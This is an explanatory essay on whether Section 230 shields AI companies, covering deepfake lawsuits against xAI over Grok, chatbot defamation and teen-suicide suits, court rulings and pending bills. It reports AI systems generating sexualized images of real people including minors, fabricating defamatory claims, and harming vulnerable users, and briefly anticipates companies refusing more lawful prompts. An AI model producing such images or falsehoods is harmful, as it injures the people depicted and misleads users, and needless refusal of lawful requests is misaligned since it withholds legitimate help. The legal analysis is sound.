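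Three Tennessee teenagers filed Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in a California federal court on March 16. It alleges that people used xAI's image generator, including through apps that licensed the technology, to make sexual abuse material from real photos of children. In July the lawyers added two plaintiffs and named Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app used against the teenagers relied on its tools. Victims can evidently have difficulty finding out whose model made an image.

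According to Lieff Cabraser, the five plaintiffs are suing under the federal trafficking statute and Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child sexual exploitation crimes seek damages. They also bring state claims for negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The trafficking claim could be especially useful because Congress exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018. The Masha's Law claim may not avoid Section 230 in the same way, since courts have generally read the exception for federal criminal law to cover prosecutions and not private suits. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) wrote that the case could test the immunity.

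Adults have filed a separate class action in the same court on a wider mix of legal theories. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) lists defamation, intrusion and misuse of likeness alongside design defect, negligence and nuisance. Pleading so many claims is normal, but it also reflects how little settled law exists on fabricated images.

The reported rulings in the St. Clair and adult class cases have addressed procedure, not Section 230. In January a federal judge denied St. Clair emergency relief but ordered xAI to explain why the court should not grant it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). In July the judge refused to delay moving her case to Texas while she challenged the transfer in the Second Circuit (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case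 Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI is suing her in Texas, claiming she broke X's terms of service by suing in New York.

xAI wanted the adult class action moved to Texas too. It argued that the plaintiffs who use X had accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs replied that the company had not proved their consent. On September 28 the judge declined to transfer or pause the case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. The location could affect the Section 230 question, since *Roommates.com* binds federal trial judges in California but not in Texas.

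Two Democratic attorneys general also sued several of Musk's companies in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If they can prove that "spicy mode" was built for that purpose, xAI will find it much harder to call Grok a neutral tool. Musk's company has also denied liability in a British lawmaker's suit over fake images of her, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). A British court would apply its own liability law, so that case is unlikely to settle anything about Section 230.

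### The DEFIANCE Act and Minnesota's ban

The Take It Down Act gives victims no damages. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit and receive sexually explicit digital forgeries, or who possess them with intent to distribute. Baldocchi puts the recovery at $150,000 to $250,000. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, and sent it to the House.

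Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill covers production. But an AI company sued under it could argue that it did not "knowingly" produce an image that its software generated automatically. The company could also raise Section 230, because the exception for federal criminal law would not cover a civil suit. The victim would then have to rely on Franks's argument about contribution.

Minnesota's law targets the companies by banning apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualized images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so the ban is easier to defend if the generated image counts partly as the company's own content.

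xAI sued to block it. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31, the day before the law took effect, and denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) recounts. He left xAI's constitutional claims for a later ruling on the state's motion to dismiss, according to Gizmodo. A federal appeals court later sided with xAI and paused the law, as CBS News reported.

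Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department sided with xAI before Judge Frank. This complicates Franks's preference for federal criminal law, which depends on the same department to prosecute.

### The First Amendment objection

A deepfake law restricts expression because of its content, and courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Privacy has helped to justify laws about real images. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court treated the state's law on such images as a privacy regulation and upheld it under a more lenient test.

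That reasoning is harder to apply to a fabricated image, and falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The lead opinion declined to treat all false statements as unprotected, though it distinguished fraud and defamation, where the falsehood causes a legally recognized harm. Franks's definition of a digital forgery fits this distinction fairly well, because it requires both a false appearance and a culpable state of mind, usually about serious harm.

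Minnesota's law is more open to challenge because it restricts a tool, not just the publication of particular images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law is not narrowly tailored. An overly broad ban could also stop lawful uses of such tools, such as adult performers making sexual images of themselves. The detection company Copyleaks believes the Grok trend began that way, according to Baldocchi.

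Franks and the law professor Ari Waldman answered the general free speech objection in a 2019 essay, *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, arguing that deepfakes themselves suppress speech because their targets withdraw from public life. Speaking to The Politic, Franks made a similar point by asking what happens to a woman's own sexual expression when the law treats a man's abuse of her as free speech.

Franks's argument that sexual deepfakes silence women gives legislators a good reason to act, especially if many women stop posting photos out of fear. But as she stressed in her 2025 testimony, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private people. A legislature that bans too much speech therefore violates it even if the law is meant to stop abusers from silencing women. Her argument helps show that a law serves a compelling interest, but it can't show that the law is narrow enough. It supports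 the Take It Down Act's ban on publishing particular images more than Minnesota's ban on the software.

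## Courts and Congress since Gonzalez v. Google

The Supreme Court did not interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez*, so the lower courts continued to disagree about it. Two federal appeals courts have since ruled against social media companies in ways that partly match Franks's view, though for different reasons. Neither case involved AI-generated content.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

TikTok's "For You Page" shows each user a stream of videos chosen by the company's algorithm. The Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old whose page included a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew about the challenge and recommended it to children anyway. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230.

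The Third Circuit revived the claims about the algorithm. Weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had described a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as the platform's own expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is under Section 230 too, so (c)(1) did not protect it. The judges limited this reasoning to videos that TikTok promoted without a specific request from the user. If Nylah had found the video by searching for it, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content.

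*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports the result, agreeing that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own design, but doubts the court's reasoning. Eric Goldman's blog post *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024) rejects the decision entirely. The court's reasoning has a serious gap. A newspaper expresses something by choosing which letters to print, but its readers still wrote the letters. If choosing other people's content always made it the platform's own, Section 230(c)(1) would protect very little of what publishers do. The court acknowledged that its holding might conflict with one of its own earlier decisions and with the views of several other circuits.

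Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, took a position closer to Franks's. He would have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful. This is roughly the distributor liability that *Zeran* ruled out. The majority said it did not need to decide whether he was right.

Franks wanted Google to lose protection for amplifying terrorist videos but keep it for using algorithms to restrict them. The majority's reasoning in *Anderson* applies to both, because a feed that demotes a video reflects the platform's judgment as much as one that promotes it. A platform sued for demoting a video would therefore have to rely on Section 230(c)(2) or the First Amendment.

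Courts in California still protect amplification. In March 2026, a federal judge let the *Bouck* suit over AI-written scam ads proceed and, on the same day, dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads. In a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, he wrote that the "core illegality" was the scammers' choice to fake the plaintiffs' endorsements. Meta therefore kept its protection for spreading a fraudulent ad but not, at that stage, for allegedly helping to write one. Franks's position on *Gonzalez* suggests she would deny protection in both cases. She would probably agree with a 2024 ruling from the same district, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, which Crowell & Moring describes as holding that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content.

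### A defense, not an immunity from suit

The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), decided on August 10, arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect young users. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others continue, and Meta appealed. A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Courts allow earlier appeals of a few rulings that a later appeal could not put right, such as one that wrongly forces a government official with immunity to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it the same kind of immunity.

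Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. Immunity from suit spares a defendant from trial even if it broke the law, and Congress rarely grants it without saying so. An antitrust statute, for example, expressly frees some defendants from the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." Meta relied mainly on Section 230's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen read this as a rule about which law prevails, and noted that Congress had added it as one of several "minor modifications" to the bill. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

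Franks has long pointed out that (c)(1) never mentions immunity, and Nguyen wrote that it "describes a defense, not an immunity." Franks concludes from this that (c)(1) blocks only defamation and similar claims. Nguyen, however, was deciding when a company may appeal, and she did not change which claims (c)(1) blocks. She repeated earlier holdings that it protects every decision to edit, remove or post third-party content and bars claims that would require a service to monitor such content. A company can still get these claims dismissed at the start of a case, but if its motion to dismiss fails, it generally has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless the courts give it special permission.

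Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objected that the panel had dismissed many earlier opinions describing Section 230 as an immunity from suit. Nguyen answered that judges had used the phrase loosely in cases that never raised the question. EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the law's policy goals.

This criticism rests on the view that early dismissal is the most valuable thing Section 230 offers, especially to small companies. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the nonprofit Internet Society, argued this at the March 2023 Senate hearing where Franks testified. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said lawsuits are easy to start and expensive to defend. The richest companies could cope, he said, but a church or community website with a discussion board would face the same liability without the same resources.

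Franks replied that litigation is "one of the most powerful ways to change an industry," even when the plaintiff loses, because discovery brings out internal documents. She had opened her testimony with the example of a famous soccer player who, in 2019, posted nude images on Facebook of a woman who had accused him of rape. A secret policy favoring celebrities stopped moderators from removing the images for more than a day, and 56 million users saw them. The public learned about the policy only from whistleblowers and journalists. Franks also answered the argument about company size by asking, "how did the big corporations get so big? Because they didn't get sued." Hany Farid added that small platforms have small problems, and that small companies in Europe comply with stricter laws quite easily.

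Her example is a good argument for discovery against a company like Facebook. It doesn't help Sullivan's church website, which probably has no secret policy to uncover and could run out of money defending a case it would eventually win. Her deliberate indifference standard could make this problem worse, because it depends on what a service's staff knew, and a judge often can't determine that before discovery.

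### Lawsuits over generated text

No US court appears to have made a final ruling on whether Section 230 covers text written by a chatbot. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, found no decision on AI-generated content as of October 2025. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* also notes that no court has explicitly extended the protection to generative AI's output. Several cases that could have answered the question ended on other grounds.

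In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation principles about fault and damages, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts, so the company did not need Section 230 to win.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been messaging a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Brittain (2025). Pete Furlong, a policy researcher who worked on the case against Character.AI,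 told Nolan that the company had not raised Section 230. He took this as some recognition that the defense probably doesn't work for chatbots. The case and four related suits settled in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*.

Furlong's inference does not hold for the whole industry. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI argued Section 230 barred the claims when the family of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT.

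Still, AI companies have mostly emphasized the First Amendment, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. That defense is hard to combine with Section 230. If a company says that a chatbot's answer is its own protected expression, it undercuts any claim that the answer is someone else's information, and under *Anderson* it would lose Section 230 protection. It could try to avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information.

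*Bouck* is the closest thing to a ruling on generated content. Meta argued that its advertising tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. The judge answered that Section 230 lets a service structure what users provide but not "create the information itself" (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). He also relied on *Forrest*, an earlier case against Meta in which the court had accepted that optimizing an ad's appearance to attract viewers was enough of a contribution to its illegality (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That is a low bar, close to the "some kind of contribution" that Franks described to The Politic.

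The judge still dismissed the investors' suit in *Bouck* in June, reasoning that if Meta had helped write the false statements, theirs was really a securities case, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. The dismissal illustrates Franks's point that a company without immunity is not necessarily liable. It also limits the weight of the ruling on Section 230. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it. But Jonathan Blavin, one of the companies' lawyers in the Ninth Circuit appeal, co-wrote an article on *Forrest* and *Bouck* that finds courts more reluctant to dismiss cases early when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

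In May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google, treating an AI Overview as the company's own content. It gave three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The overview used its own words and structure, it made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, because they could not sue the source websites for statements those sites never made. German law already made search engines liable for other people's content once someone notified them of an obvious violation. The judges were therefore choosing between two kinds of liability, whereas an American court that applies Section 230 may leave the victim with no claim against the company. Google said it would appeal, Security Management reports.

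### Excluding AI or changing the general rule

Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would explicitly deny companies Section 230 protection from civil or criminal liability for what their generative AI systems produce. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill stalled.

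Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks Section 230 as written already excludes a model's output. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he still asked Congress to pass an explicit exclusion, because "textually plain answers do not always survive contact with courts." He had *Zeran* in mind. Reason warns that an exclusion could hold back innovation and deprive people of useful tools.

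In her 2023 testimony, Franks proposed rewriting Section 230(c)(1) for every kind of service. Her version would replace "information" with "speech" and would protect a service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of that speech only if another provider had *wholly* provided it. A service would lose protection if it "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from the speech," or if it showed deliberate indifference to the harm.

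Her testimony did not apply this wording to AI, so what follows is inference. In the "undress" example, the user has not wholly provided the image, because the model drew the body. xAI would therefore lose protection without anyone having to show that it contributed materially to the illegality or ignored a complaint. The two proposals agree on this case but not on some others:

| Case | Excluding generative AI | Franks's amendment |
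|---|---|---|
| Grok undresses a woman in a photo | Not protected | Not protected |
| A chatbot repeats a libel that a user dictated | Not protected | Protected, unless an exception applies |
| A platform ignores a victim's complaint about an uploaded deepfake | Protected | Not protected |
| A user advertises an illegal gun sale | Protected | Protected only if the ad counts as speech and no exception applies |

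Franks's version would do more for victims of deepfakes, since it also covers platforms that host images made elsewhere. But read literally, "wholly" would remove protection from a service that accurately translated a post or added automatic captions to a video. A court could avoid this by ignoring contributions unrelated to the illegality, but it would then be applying the material contribution test again, which Franks considers too uncertain.

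The revenue clause is even broader. A platform funded by advertising earns money from most of what its users post, so almost any large commercial service might lose protection. The word "intentionally" might narrow the clause. At the hearing, Franks described a more modest aim of denying immunity to platforms that "knowingly promote harmful content," but Congress would need to write that limit into the text.

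Franks wants to replace "information" with "speech" because companies invoke free speech to defend a law that also protects sales and payments. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether armbands and flags count as expression, and she wants companies to show that what they are defending is speech too. Eric Schnapper, who argued *Gonzalez* for the family, doubted that this would work. He told the senators he could easily imagine lawyers arguing that "speech" still covered everything the committee thought it had removed. He was probably right, because a gun advertisement is made of words and, after *Moody*, platforms can argue that even the arrangement of a feed is expressive. The change would also do little about deepfakes, since courts usually treat images as expression.

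### The lesson of SESTA/FOSTA

Franks opposes amending Section 230 one category at a time, and her main example is SESTA/FOSTA, the 2018 legislation that removed protection for some sex trafficking claims. Sex workers have said it made their work more dangerous. Franks told the Senate that Congress should have listened to the people most likely to be affected. She also thought carving out one kind of bad behavior invites mistakes, because it leaves the basic incentive in place. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had worked on the legislation, said people had told her that courts were still using Section 230 to block some trafficking victims' cases.

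Franks gave this answer three months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. Her reasoning seems to be an argument against the bill, since at the same hearing she declined to treat AI as a separate category of harm.

But if services responded to SESTA/FOSTA by removing lawful material to avoid liability for one crime, a general standard covering every kind of harm would give them more reasons to do so. Senator Alex Padilla asked Franks whether Congress could change Section 230 without encouraging companies to remove lawful posts, especially those of marginalized groups. She answered that companies can already remove whatever they like, and that losing immunity would not make them automatically liable. Both points are true, but companies might still remove more than they do now. An exclusion for generative AI carries less of this risk because it gives a platform no new reason to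 delete what its users wrote, but AI companies might respond by refusing more lawful prompts.

### Where the bills stand

By March 2026, Hawley had joined Senator Dick Durbin on legislation to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and Carson urged the Senate Commerce Committee to move quickly on it. The committee's chairman was Cruz, who had blocked the 2023 bill. Congress had not enacted an exclusion by August, when the Ninth Circuit listed the statute's exceptions and none concerned AI. Subsection (c)(1) also kept its original wording, with none of Franks's proposed changes. According to Nolan, Hawley has continued to call for repealing Section 230 entirely.

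Carson also warned against proposals to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Defamation, negligence and product liability claims mostly arise under state law. If Congress blocked those claims too, a person harmed by a chatbot could have no case even if Section 230 did not apply.
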